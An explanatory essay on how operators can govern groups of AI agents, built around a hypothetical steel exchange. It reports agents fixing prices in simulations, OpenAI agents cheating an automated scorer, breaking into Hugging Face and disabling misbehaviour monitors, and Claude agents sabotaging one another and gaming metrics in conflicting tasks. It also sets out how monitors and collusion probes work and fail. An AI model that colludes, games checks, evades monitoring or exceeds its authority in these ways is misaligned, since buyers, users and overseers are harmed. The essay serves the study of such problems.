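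Suppose two sellers have the same costs, and buyers always choose the lower price. If both charge the monopoly price, they split a total profit of Π a week. Either could undercut the other by a cent and take almost all of Π for one week. The other would then permanently cut its price to cost, and neither would make a profit again.

Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor *δ*, which is what a euro of next week's profit is worth to the seller today. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower if the market might close before next week. A seller that keeps colluding earns

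Π/2 + *δ*Π/2 + *δ*²Π/2 + … = Π / (2(1 − *δ*))

while a seller that undercuts earns Π once. Colluding is at least as good if Π / (2(1 − *δ*)) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

*δ* ≥ 1/2

With *n* sellers, each has a smaller share to lose by cheating, so the condition becomes *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Three sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.67, and eight need at least 0.875.

Fast reactions make the condition easier to meet, because *δ* covers only the time until rivals respond. An impatient seller might value a euro of profit a year from now at 40 cents. If prices change once a year, its *δ* is 0.4, and two such sellers cannot sustain collusion. If prices change monthly, its *δ* is about 0.93, which is enough for eight such sellers to sustain it. AI agents can change prices every few seconds, so impatience is hardly an obstacle to collusion between them.

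Visible prices help the colluders as well. If a rival takes *k* rounds to notice a price cut, the cheater gets the whole market for *k* rounds, and two sellers can sustain collusion only if their discount factor *δ* satisfies *δ*ᵏ ≥ 1/2. With a ten-round delay, *δ* has to be at least 0.93, compared with 0.5 for a one-round delay.

Meeting the condition makes collusion possible but not inevitable. Selling at cost is also a Nash equilibrium, and the sellers still have to settle on the same high price.

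### Simulated sellers that fixed prices

Language-model agents seem to start colluding quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic described experiments in which three to eight agents played a Bertrand game, where sellers compete by setting prices. All had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

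When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny using a public list of prices. That result is harder to interpret, since sellers with equal costs also charge equal prices when they compete fiercely. How far prices stayed above the wholesale cost would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic's account doesn't give that figure.

The agents may not have needed the threat of a price war to keep prices high. Anthropic found that agents on the same model often make the same choice independently. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared codebase the same name. Copies of a model that face the same costs might therefore all pick the same high price in the first round. Buyers would pay just as much as if the agents had colluded, but a rule against communication or retaliation would not cover this.

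Older models also fixed prices. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds with an optional chat channel. The share of games with strong signs of illegal coordination ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Another language model judged the games, so the percentages are rough, but agents often bluntly proposed minimum prices in their messages. The prompts mentioned neither collusion nor competition law, and told agents that someone else handled risk checks. When the experimenters stopped sellers from messaging each other, some sellers arranged prices with a buyer instead.

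### When isolated agents found one another

Agents also coordinated without permission in real incidents in 2026, though not to fix prices. The best documented is the July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI says it had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things.

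Collusion usually began with an agent whose task was impossible. It looked for a way to cheat, found other agents doing the same, and joined them in trying to fool the automated scorer. The agents built their own institution, with task owners, holds, vetoes and signed messages to guard against impersonation. It occasionally restrained them. When one agent asked whether it might email a real person to get access to data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. But the agents also used the institution to organise the intrusion. Of 533 agents active on the shared message board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined in, although many had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

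The agents were also wrong about what they needed. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer, but it did not. Simon (2026) points out in *The Crowd in the Machine* that a group can coordinate well while holding false beliefs and acting outside its authority.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for these tests, but some security monitoring was still running. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the company failed to act on several such warnings. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI began its own investigation on 19 July, after an alert about unusual account activity on its systems, which had played no part in the intrusion. The next day, the company connected its agents to the intrusion.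 By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

It is uncertain how well the agents coordinated. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, to read the transcripts, and they warn that it may have exaggerated the coordination. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigation covered, agreed the list of questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. It is also unclear how far the group corrupted its members, since Anderson notes that they had probably been trying to cheat before they found the group.

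In September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported a second case. Four researchers had found about 18,000 posts on a public website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were sharing answers to web-research tasks. The researchers believe that this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had discovered the posts before they did. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation. Days later, Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reported that researchers had found more than ten further websites.

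The problem has appeared in more than one company's models. Anderson describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other test runs and used accounts that other agents had created. One instance also pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson considers the coordination less egregious than in the OpenAI case.

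Agents may also disable the systems that monitor them. On 21 October, Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, reported that OpenAI had announced that its agents had disabled parts of a system meant to detect misbehaviour. If even one agent does this, collusion becomes easier for all the others.

The theory of repeated games explains only part of the Hugging Face case. Some agents ran experiments for the group that risked or ended their own runs, and once a run ended, nobody could reward or punish the agent. The sacrifice was sometimes small, because many agents believed that their own tasks were already lost. An AI classifier judged that 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak were interested in the scorer, and that only 21 wanted to help other agents. Still, an operator can't count on colluding agents to have the self-interest that makes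 human cartels fragile.

### Borrowing from competition law

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* groups human remedies for collusion into five types: sanctions, leniency for informers, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. All five have plausible counterparts on the steel exchange, with some complications.

Sanctions have to be based on what the group gains. If two sellers gain €50,000 when one leaks a bid to the other, the expected penalties on the two together must exceed €50,000, even if the leaker earns little directly. According to the paper, coordination is difficult to attribute to particular agents, and an agent is easy to copy or modify afterwards. The exchange would therefore do better to fine the firms.

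Auditors can look for pricing patterns that suggest tacit collusion. When one seller cuts its price, competing sellers tend to match the cut and keep the lower price, while colluding sellers may punish the cut and then return to the old price. An auditor could also compare prices with the costs in a sample of sellers' accounts. Neither check proves an agreement, and colluding agents can learn to avoid whatever pattern the auditor looks for. The paper lists this adaptation as an unsolved problem.

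Changing the market itself is appealing because it doesn't require the exchange to identify anyone. The exchange could hide each seller's prices from its rivals, but for two sellers with a weekly discount factor of 0.99, it would have to hide price cuts for 69 weeks to make cheating worthwhile. The losing seller would notice much sooner that its orders had stopped. Combining many small orders into a few large auctions works better against impatient sellers, because a cheater wins more at once and its rivals wait longer to retaliate. Admitting more sellers also helps, provided they don't all behave like copies of one another.

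The exchange's governance rules could require firms to disclose their agents' models and limit how many competing sellers use the same one. This would make sellers' agents less likely to behave alike by accident, but agents running different models can still agree on a price if they can communicate.

### Would a copy inform on a copy?

Leniency gives a member of a cartel a reason to betray it. Suppose two sellers have fixed prices, the fine is 100 each, and the exchange has a 20% chance of proving the case without an informer. If both stay silent, each expects to pay 20. If only one informs, that seller pays nothing and the other pays 100. If both inform at once, each has an even chance of being treated as first and paying nothing, so each expects to pay 50.

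| | B stays silent | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | −20, −20 | −100, 0 |
| A informs | 0, −100 | −50, −50 |

A and B each do better by informing, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but here the operator wants the agents to defect.

The offer is less effective if the sellers could keep colluding. If continued collusion would earn each seller another 30, mutual silence is worth 10 to each and informing on a silent partner is worth 0, so a seller who expects the other to stay silent does better by staying silent too. A reward of 15 for the first informer would make informing the better choice again. The reward has to be smaller than the partner's fine, or two sellers could profit by forming cartels and taking turns to report them.

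Copies of one model are a harder case. If both have the same prompt and see the same evidence, they will probably make the same choice, which leaves only the top-left and bottom-right cells. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice would lose 20 by staying silent and 50 by informing, so it has a reason to stay silent even though the cartel will not continue. The exchange could forgive every member that informs before an investigation starts, so that both copies would lose nothing by informing. But the members of any cartel could then escape their fines by confessing together, and the copies would still stay silent if continued collusion were worth enough.

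The evidence from real agents isn't encouraging. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans or reporting the others to anyone outside the group, and none did so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it. These cases don't test leniency, because nobody had offered the agents a reward, immunity or a reporting channel. An exchange could easily provide all three and state in its rules that reporting collusion is part of every agent's job.

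Copies also don't always cooperate with one another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and then all defected at the same time. In a cartel, this behavior would lead to several confessions at once. Researchers could test whether copies are more likely to protect a cartel or report it by adding a report button to the pricing game, varying the reward, and comparing groups of copies with groups of different models. Until then, it is safer to offer leniency to the firms than to their agents, because the firms are not copies of one another and can search their own agents' records for evidence.

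### Looking for collusion inside the models

Agents may hide agreements in messages that seem innocent. Researchers at Oxford's Witt Lab tested whether these agreements can still be detected in the models' activations, their internal activity as they process text. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes the researchers' benchmark, NARCBench, which includes committee votes, sabotaged code reviews and stock-market manipulation. In its blackjack game, one agent counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a teammate when to raise its bets. The pair invents a new code before every game.

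The team trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise activations associated with collusion. They then combined the signals from the whole group, for example by checking whether some agents stood apart from the rest. Across four families of open-weight models, the best method for each family scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on the blackjack game, even though the probes were trained on a very different kind of interaction. The score is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen colluding game as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers instead told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every run as collusion.

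Those scores somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they use the best of several techniques for each family. The probes were less reliable on the other scenarios. An operator also can't determine from a high ranking score where to set the alarm threshold, and when collusion is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than real detections. It is also unclear whether a probe trained on secret signalling would detect agents that simply match a public price.

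The main obstacle for the steel exchange is access. The probes need the activations of every agent in the group, but each firm's agent may run with a different provider. The exchange would have to persuade the providers to run the probes and pool the results, or require members to use models it hosts. An AI developer that runs all the agents in its own tests, as in the Hugging Face case, doesn't have this problem.

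### The same agreement can help or harm

Even if an operator could detect all coordination among agents, it would still have to work out which coordination to stop. If the thousand purchasing agents agree to send fewer queries to the shared price server, everyone gets faster quotes, but if ten sellers agree to put less steel on the market, buyers pay more. In both cases, agents limit what they do on the understanding that others will too. The difficulty of telling harmful coordination from useful coordination is what *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* calls the boundary problem.

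Banning all contact between agents would prevent useful agreements as well as harmful ones. Anthropic gave agents a system with limited capacity for running jobs and no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded it with automated requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on good practice, but a very similar facility let its simulated sellers fix prices by round 3.

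One way to identify collusion is to ask whom an agreement disadvantages and whether they had a say in it. By that test, agents may agree on query limits in a forum that every user of the server can join, but sellers may not discuss prices, because the buyers who would pay them are absent. collusion.wiki uses a different test, under which agents collude if they help one another do better on their tasks by means their developers did not intend. That test suits an evaluation, but on an exchange it would not count a cartel as collusion if the agents' developers had intended it.

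Developers face the same difficulty when they train agents. Anderson reports that OpenAI blames part of the agents' deference to one another on training them to work as subordinates of other agents. OpenAI now plans to teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*). That might have kept many agents out of the Hugging Face attack, but it wouldn't stop sellers from fixing prices over a channel the exchange had approved. Training agents to stand up to others can also backfire. After Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist hostile agents, Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in a simulated contest between vending businesses. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

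## What happens when norms conflict or leave gaps?

A norm conflict is a situation in which an agent cannot comply with all the norms that apply to it, even if it was built to keep every rule. Suppose the steel exchange requires sellers to tell buyers about any known defect in their steel, but also forbids members to pass on test results that a laboratory has marked confidential. A seller's agent then receives a confidential result showing cracks in a batch it has just sold. The agent will break one of these norms whether or not it tells the buyer.

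*Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environment* (Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2007) says that such conflicts cause "a paralysis" in agents that comply with norms. An unverified agent may instead do whatever suits it and cite the norm that supports its choice, and a monitor can't tell from the record whether it had a better reason. Sometimes a third option satisfies both norms. If the batch were still unsold, for example, the agent could withdraw it.

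### Which norm gives way

Lawyers traditionally use three rules to resolve conflicts between norms. A norm from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority, a more specific norm overrides a more general one, and a later norm overrides an earlier one. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) gives the example of a sister who told you weeks ago not to help her cook and has just asked you to help with some vegetables. Her request is later and more specific, so you should help.

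The three rules can also disagree. Suppose the exchange's members adopted the confidentiality norm in 2023 as part of its charter, and the norm covers every laboratory result. In 2026 the trade manager, who has less authority than the members, ordered sellers to disclose any laboratory result that shows cracks in steel meant for bridges. The agent must keep quiet if the norm with more authority wins, but must disclose the result if the more specific or the newer norm wins. The exchange needs a further rule that ranks the three. Ranking authority first could let somebody build a bridge with cracked steel, while ranking specificity first would let the trade manager undo the charter by writing enough narrow exceptions.

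Preferring the more specific norm doesn't always resolve a conflict either. In the original example, some defects don't appear in any confidential result and some confidential results don't show a defect, so neither norm is a special case of the other.

### Finding conflicts by program

The exchange would do better to find such conflicts before an agent runs into them. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2009), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, describe a program that does this. It compares a prohibition with an obligation or a permission and reports a conflict if three things are true:

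1. Both norms can apply to the same agent, in the same role, doing the same thing.
2. At least one case meets the conditions of both.
3. Both are in force at the same time.

Suppose sellers must disclose test results for plates 10 to 50 mm thick, and must not disclose them for plates 5 to 60 mm thick. The program removes the overlap, from 10 to 50 mm, by narrowing one of the norms. If it narrows the ban, two smaller bans remain, one for plates at least 5 mm but less than 10 mm thick, and one for plates more than 50 mm and up to 60 mm thick. The operator decides in advance which norm to narrow, for example the older one. If no such policy applies, the program narrows whichever norm it is adding.

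If a new norm conflicts with ten existing norms that have three conditions each, the program may have to split the new norm into 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions, though Vasconcelos and colleagues think so many conflicts are unlikely in practice. Repealing a norm is also laborious, because the program has to go back to the state before it adopted the norm and then add all the later norms again.

Some conflicts can be detected only by knowing what an action involves. In the paper's main example, a commander must evacuate stranded aid workers, but helicopters must not fly in bad weather and the team must not share intelligence from its drones. The program has a list of what each action requires, so it can work out that evacuating means flying. One solution is an exception to the flying ban for this commander and this location. Another is an exception to the ban on sharing intelligence, so that a second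 team with helicopters nearby can do the rescue. Either exception removes the contradiction, but the first still requires the commander to fly in dangerous weather. The program presents the options and leaves the choice to a person.

The program also reports conflicts that an agent could easily avoid. In another example, one norm requires an agent to place a sensor within a rectangle on a map, and a second norm bans sensors from most of that rectangle. An agent that has to place only one sensor could put it in the rest of the rectangle.

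Other conflicts go undetected. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues) surveys several dozen papers and reports that every detection method compares only two norms at a time. Suppose a purchasing agent must buy 40 tonnes today, spend at most €20,000 and buy only from certified sellers. Certified sellers charge €600 a tonne and uncertified sellers charge €450. The agent can keep any two of these norms but not all three, so a program that checks them in pairs misses the conflict.

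### Duties that begin with a breach

Some duties exist only because an agent has already broken a norm. A seller's agent must not leak a confidential result, but if it does, it should warn the laboratory at once. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) points out that standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation and permission, becomes inconsistent when it has to represent such duties. A version of a well-known puzzle shows why:

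- The agent must not leak the result.
- It ought to be that if the agent doesn't leak, it sends no warning.
- If the agent leaks, it must send a warning.
- The agent has leaked.

The first two statements imply that the agent must not send a warning, and the last two imply that it must. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both duties at once, although people easily see that the agent should warn the laboratory. Programs like the one that handles late payments on the exchange avoid the puzzle because a recorded breach triggers the next duty.

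The operator also has to set fines so that an agent loses less by keeping the second duty than by breaking it. If the fine for a leak is €5,000 and the exchange discovers 30% of unreported leaks, an agent expects to lose €5,000 by sending the warning and only €1,500 by hiding the leak. To make reporting the better choice, the exchange would have to cut the fine for reported leaks below €1,500 or raise the fine for hidden ones above about €16,700.

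### Two institutions and one agent

Ranking norms by authority settles conflicts between institutions only if they share a higher authority. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) observes that agents belong to a single normative system only in an ideal case. Priority rules can settle conflicts within one system if its members agree on them, but two institutions may each put their own norms first.

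Suppose the laboratory enforces the confidentiality norm with a €5,000 fine for leaks, while the exchange fines sellers €2,000 for hiding a defect. An agent that wants to pay as little as possible keeps quiet. If the exchange raises its fine to €6,000, the agent discloses, until the laboratory raises its own fine above that. The outcome depends on which institution sets the higher fine, which may have little to do with which norm matters more. The two institutions could agree on an exception for dangerous defects. Until they do, the exchange can at least require members to declare their outside duties when they join.

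### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic has tested what Claude agents do when their instructions conflict and nobody has decided whose take priority. In each episode, three copies of one model had to migrate the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, from Python to another language. Each had a different target language, and none knew about the others at first. Episodes lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 with each model.

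No agent faced a norm conflict in the strict sense, because each had only one instruction. The program that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe would not have detected a problem, since it checks for a prohibition and another norm that apply to the same agent.

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They shut down one another's programs, blocked one another's access and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

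- **Force.** An agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity.** All but one of the agents refused to carry on.
- **Truce.** All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled.** The conflict was still going on at the end.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

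The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some episodes the agents agreed on a truce only after one had won by force. Anthropic concludes that being more capable does not make a model more cooperative, and that capable models can use force sooner. Many of the agents that made peace apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. They did what a duty that applies after a violation would have required, although they had no such rule.

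Even when the agents reached a truce, the right people hadn't necessarily made the decision. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to find the best-performing language. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in one reasoning trace it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. Passivity has a similar fault, because the agent least willing to stop gets the backend.

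A rule of priority could have prevented most of the fighting if the server had enforced it. For example, the server could have let only the first agent to register change the backend, and told the other two who had access and why. A written rule alone might have failed, since an agent with administrator rights could still have locked the others out. Registration order is also an arbitrary basis for choosing a programming language, so an arbiter could instead have asked the users which one they wanted. Asking takes longer, but even an hour's wait would have been better than four hours of sabotage. Anthropic tested neither remedy. Repeating the episodes with a written rule, an access lock and an arbiter in turn would show how much each one helps the models that handled the conflict worst.

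### Cases that no norm covers

Sometimes no norm covers the case an arbiter has to decide. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't specify what the parties should do if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

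People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and some facts can't be proved to whoever enforces the contract. They also leave some gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a court decide once more is known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions, which score an AI system's behaviour during training, have gaps for much the same reasons. They think rewards routinely fail to capture what people want, and that this is largely unavoidable. The norms of an exchange are unlikely to be any more complete.

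Enforcing only the part of a task that is easy to measure can make the rest worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about which repairs they need. If the steel exchange fines late deliveries but can't observe inspections, sellers may save time by inspecting less. A smaller fine for lateness could then make the steel safer.

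### A loss that no fine removes

In May 2026, Huang and colleagues used the idea of incomplete contracts to prove a theorem about the limits of institutions. In their model, the world can be in any of several states, each with a known probability. Welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs and depends on both their actions and the state. A mechanism can use fines, rewards, restrictions or recommendations, but it has to treat two states alike if its rules can't distinguish them.

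For example, a seller's agent has a batch of steel with a 20% chance of hidden cracks. Only the agent knows whether the batch is cracked, and nobody can prove later whether it was. The exchange can observe only whether the agent ships the batch or holds it back. The seller gains more by shipping a cracked batch than a sound one, because it could sell a sound batch elsewhere but would have to scrap a cracked one. The table shows what each side gains if the agent ships.

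| Batch | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (80%) | €5,000 | €5,000 | €10,000 |
| Cracked (20%) | €6,000 | −€16,000 | −€10,000 |

Ideally, the agent would ship the sound batches and hold back the cracked ones, for an average gain of €8,000 a batch. But the exchange can set only one fine for shipping. If the fine is below €5,000, the agent ships everything and the average gain is €6,000. If it is between €5,000 and €6,000, the agent ships only the cracked batches. If it is above €6,000, the agent ships nothing and the gain is zero. The highest average gain the exchange can achieve is therefore €6,000 a batch, which is €2,000 less than the ideal.

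The general proof compares the highest possible welfare in each state with the welfare in the best Nash equilibrium under the mechanism. It assumes that whatever the mechanism, there is some chance of a state in which no welfare-maximising combination of actions is an equilibrium. In such a state, self-interested agents fall short of the maximum. In every other state they can at most reach it, so on average they fall short. Huang and colleagues also show that the average loss is at least

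*p* × *γ*

where *p* is the probability of the least likely state and *γ* is the smallest amount of welfare that a wrong choice can cost. In the steel example, this is 0.2 × €10,000, or €2,000, which is exactly the loss.

The proof is short because the assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. The more informative part of the paper identifies when the assumption holds. It holds, for example, when a harmful choice leaves the same evidence as the best choice, so no penalty can single it out, or when an agent gains more from the harmful choice than the largest penalty available. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails if a contract can cover everything relevant, or if penalties are unlimited and depend on the right outcome. Because of these exceptions, the conference abstract's claim that "no common mechanism" can remove the loss needs the qualifier "common".

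The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole have objected that parties unable to describe future events can still write a contract in terms of payoffs. This works if the parties can forecast those payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, but other economists have disputed whether they can.

### Agents that count other agents' gains

In the steel example, a prosocial agent adds λ times total welfare to its own payoff. Shipping a cracked batch would gain it €6,000 but reduce total welfare by €10,000, so it holds the batch back if λ is above 0.6. It still ships sound batches, and the exchange doesn't need a fine.

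Huang and colleagues tested such agents with five language models in two kinds of game. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which the agents also chose between high and low effort. The agents could agree on a contract first, but the contract could not mention effort because nobody could observe it. The table shows how often both agents cooperated with high effort, which was the best joint outcome.

| Goal in the prompt | No contract | Unenforced contract | Contract enforced by software |
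|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| None | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Group's payoff | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Two results fit the theorem. Enforcement made selfish agents cooperate in 82% of games, but they often skimped on effort that the contract couldn't cover. In a version without hidden effort, selfish agents did only 16 percentage points worse than prosocial ones under enforced contracts, a difference that could be due to chance.

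The middle row, where the prompt told agents to be neither prosocial nor selfish, fits less well with the paper's conclusion that cooperation requires prosocial agents. Even an unenforced, incomplete contract, which couldn't mention effort, raised these agents' share of best outcomes from 9% to 89%. However, one published prompt told agents to honour their commitment, so some of them may just have been following that instruction.

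In the other game, five agents fished from a lake that held up to 100 tons. In the simpler version, the remaining fish doubled every month, so the group could take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 600 in a year. Across all the contract conditions, replacing five selfish agents with prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the lake productive for about four months longer. In the simpler version, unenforced rules raised the catch by about 32 tons, while rules enforced by software lowered it by about 28. The agents often set catch limits far too low and kept emergency limits after the fish had recovered.

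Huang and colleagues warn that even one selfish agent can cause a collapse, and an exchange whose members write their own prompts can't guarantee that none of its agents is selfish.

It also matters whose welfare an agent counts. Sellers that maximised the combined profit of all sellers would act as a perfectly coordinated cartel. To avoid this, they would have to count the buyers' welfare too, and perhaps that of the people who drive over the bridges.

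### From lost welfare to unsafe agents

An institution can lose welfare and still be safe. In the steel example, a fine above €6,000 keeps every cracked batch off the market, but it also ends the trade, and this loses an average of €8,000 a batch compared with the ideal. If cracked steel could bring down a bridge and do €10 million of damage, the exchange should choose that fine, and the average loss would still be only €8,000 a batch. Where doing nothing is safe, an institution can prevent harm by forbidding more, as long as its penalties or blocks work, and the theorem then describes the welfare it gives up to do so.

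Doing nothing isn't always safe. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a robot told to protect a vase might be carrying medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need. If the institution can't tell an emergency from an ordinary delivery, a strict rule against breaking vases may lead to patients' deaths, while a looser rule may lead to needless damage. The theorem describes a safety problem only in cases like this, where acting and not acting can both do serious harm and nobody can verify which was right, so it doesn't show that institutions cannot make agents safe.

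Institutions can also fill gaps after the fact. Suppose a court could examine the steel a year later, and would hold the seller liable for half of the cracked batches and, wrongly, for 2% of the sound ones. With damages of €13,000, the seller expects to lose €6,500 by shipping a cracked batch, which is more than it gains, and only €260 by shipping a sound one. So it ships only the sound batches, and the €2,000 loss almost disappears. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the later evidence distinguishes two states that the exchange had to treat alike. The exchange can also revise its norms to cover similar cases in the future.

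This works only if money can make up for the harm, the firm can still pay, and someone renegotiates a rule that has failed. When an enforced contract was provably inefficient, the fishing agents renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds.

Until a court rules on a gap, an agent has to guess how the court would fill it. An agent that guesses well and acts on its guess already has much of the judgement that the institution was supposed to replace. For other agents, the exchange could set a default. An agent could then take an action that no norm covers only if somebody could undo it, and would otherwise have to wait for an answer from the exchange. If the exchange handled a million orders a day and one in ten thousand raised such a question, it would have to answer 100 a day. At twenty minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work, or four to five people working full-time.

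## Who enforces the rules when the enforcers are AI agents too?

An exchange that needs four or five people to answer questions about its norms could save money by giving that job to AI agents, and it could also have them read the logs, judge breaches and choose the fines. But a monitor that runs on a language model is itself an unverified agent. It may misread a case, accept a bribe or protect the agent it is judging, so it needs its own monitor, which would also need one, and so on.

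If one monitor can watch ten agents, the thousand purchasing agents need only three levels of monitors. A hundred monitors watch the agents, ten watch those monitors, and one, which nobody watches, watches the ten. Each level reduces the risk if it fails independently of the others. Suppose each monitor has a 10% chance of being corrupt and honest monitors catch everything. A violation then gets past one level 10% of the time, two levels 1% of the time and all three 0.1% of the time. But if all three levels run on the same model, and that model has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the violation gets past all three 10% of the time.

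### Guards for the guards

Hurwicz (2007) took up this regress in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He argues that a Nash equilibrium does not enforce itself. With a fine of 2 for flooding the price server, each agent's best choice was to limit its requests, but only among the moves in the table. An agent could also bribe the monitor or tamper with the log. Hurwicz calls the game that includes such illegal moves the "true game", and enforcement succeeds only if legal moves are still more attractive than illegal ones in that game.

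He gives several reasons why the chain of guards watching guards need not go on forever. Some enforcement is mechanical, such as a device in a car park that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some officials, whom he calls intervenors, are honest by conviction and have enough power to keep those below them honest. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption, which gives even a selfish supervisor a reason to stop it. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, with guard 2 watching guard 1, guard 3 watching guard 2 and guard 1 watching guard 3.

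An exchange could easily build the circle out of agents, but it is a weak solution. Hurwicz says it works if watching produces honest behaviour, but that is in doubt because three guards could also divide the treasure among themselves. An intervenor among AI agents would be an individually aligned monitor, and the operator would have to confirm that it was aligned. That is hard, though less work than confirming it for a thousand agents.

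### Punishing those who fail to punish

If agents are to keep one another honest, somebody has to penalise those that ignore violations. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and ran it for much longer.

Twenty agents each have a boldness and a vengefulness between 0 and 1. When an agent gets a chance to cheat, it knows how likely each of the others is to see it, and it cheats if its boldness exceeds that probability. The cheat gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. An agent that sees the cheating punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness, in which case the cheat loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. After four rounds, the highest scorers leave two copies of themselves and the lowest leave none, with occasional random changes.

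Agents lose points when they punish, and those that leave it to others do better, so vengefulness declines and cheating takes over. Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone they see failing to punish. This again takes 9 points from the agent punished and 2 from the punisher. The norm against cheating took hold in all five of his 100-generation runs.

Galan and Izquierdo ran the model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once cheating is rare, the few remaining cases are those that hardly anyone can see. An agent that notices one and does nothing is unlikely to be caught either, so vengefulness gradually declines until cheating is advantageous again. Raising the reward for cheating from 3 points to 10 made the norm hold in almost all runs, because more frequent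 cheating kept exposing the agents that failed to punish it. When they instead divided the points lost through metanorm punishment by ten, the norm collapsed quickly.

An operator that keeps only the cheapest language-model monitors would select against vigilance in much the same way, even though these monitors don't reproduce. On an exchange where nearly everyone pays on time, a monitor that checks nothing produces almost the same record as a careful one. The operator can tell them apart by planting violations, which has the same effect as the extra cheating in the simulation.

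Agents can also turn punishment against those who enforce the norm. Anagnou and Salge describe experiments by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents came to punish those who failed to punish cheats. But when the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished anyone who punished it. Horiguchi and colleagues think these agents saw punishing cheats as disrupting order.

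### What a published rule can change

Suppose every enforcer is an agent that is free to enforce a rule or ignore it. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) argue in *Laws and Authority* that passing a law doesn't change what anyone can do. People can still steal when theft is illegal, and jailers can lock somebody up with or without a statute. If people care only about physical outcomes, a law also doesn't change their preferences or the results of their actions, so it can't change the set of Nash equilibria. It can only lead people to expect one of the equilibria that already existed.

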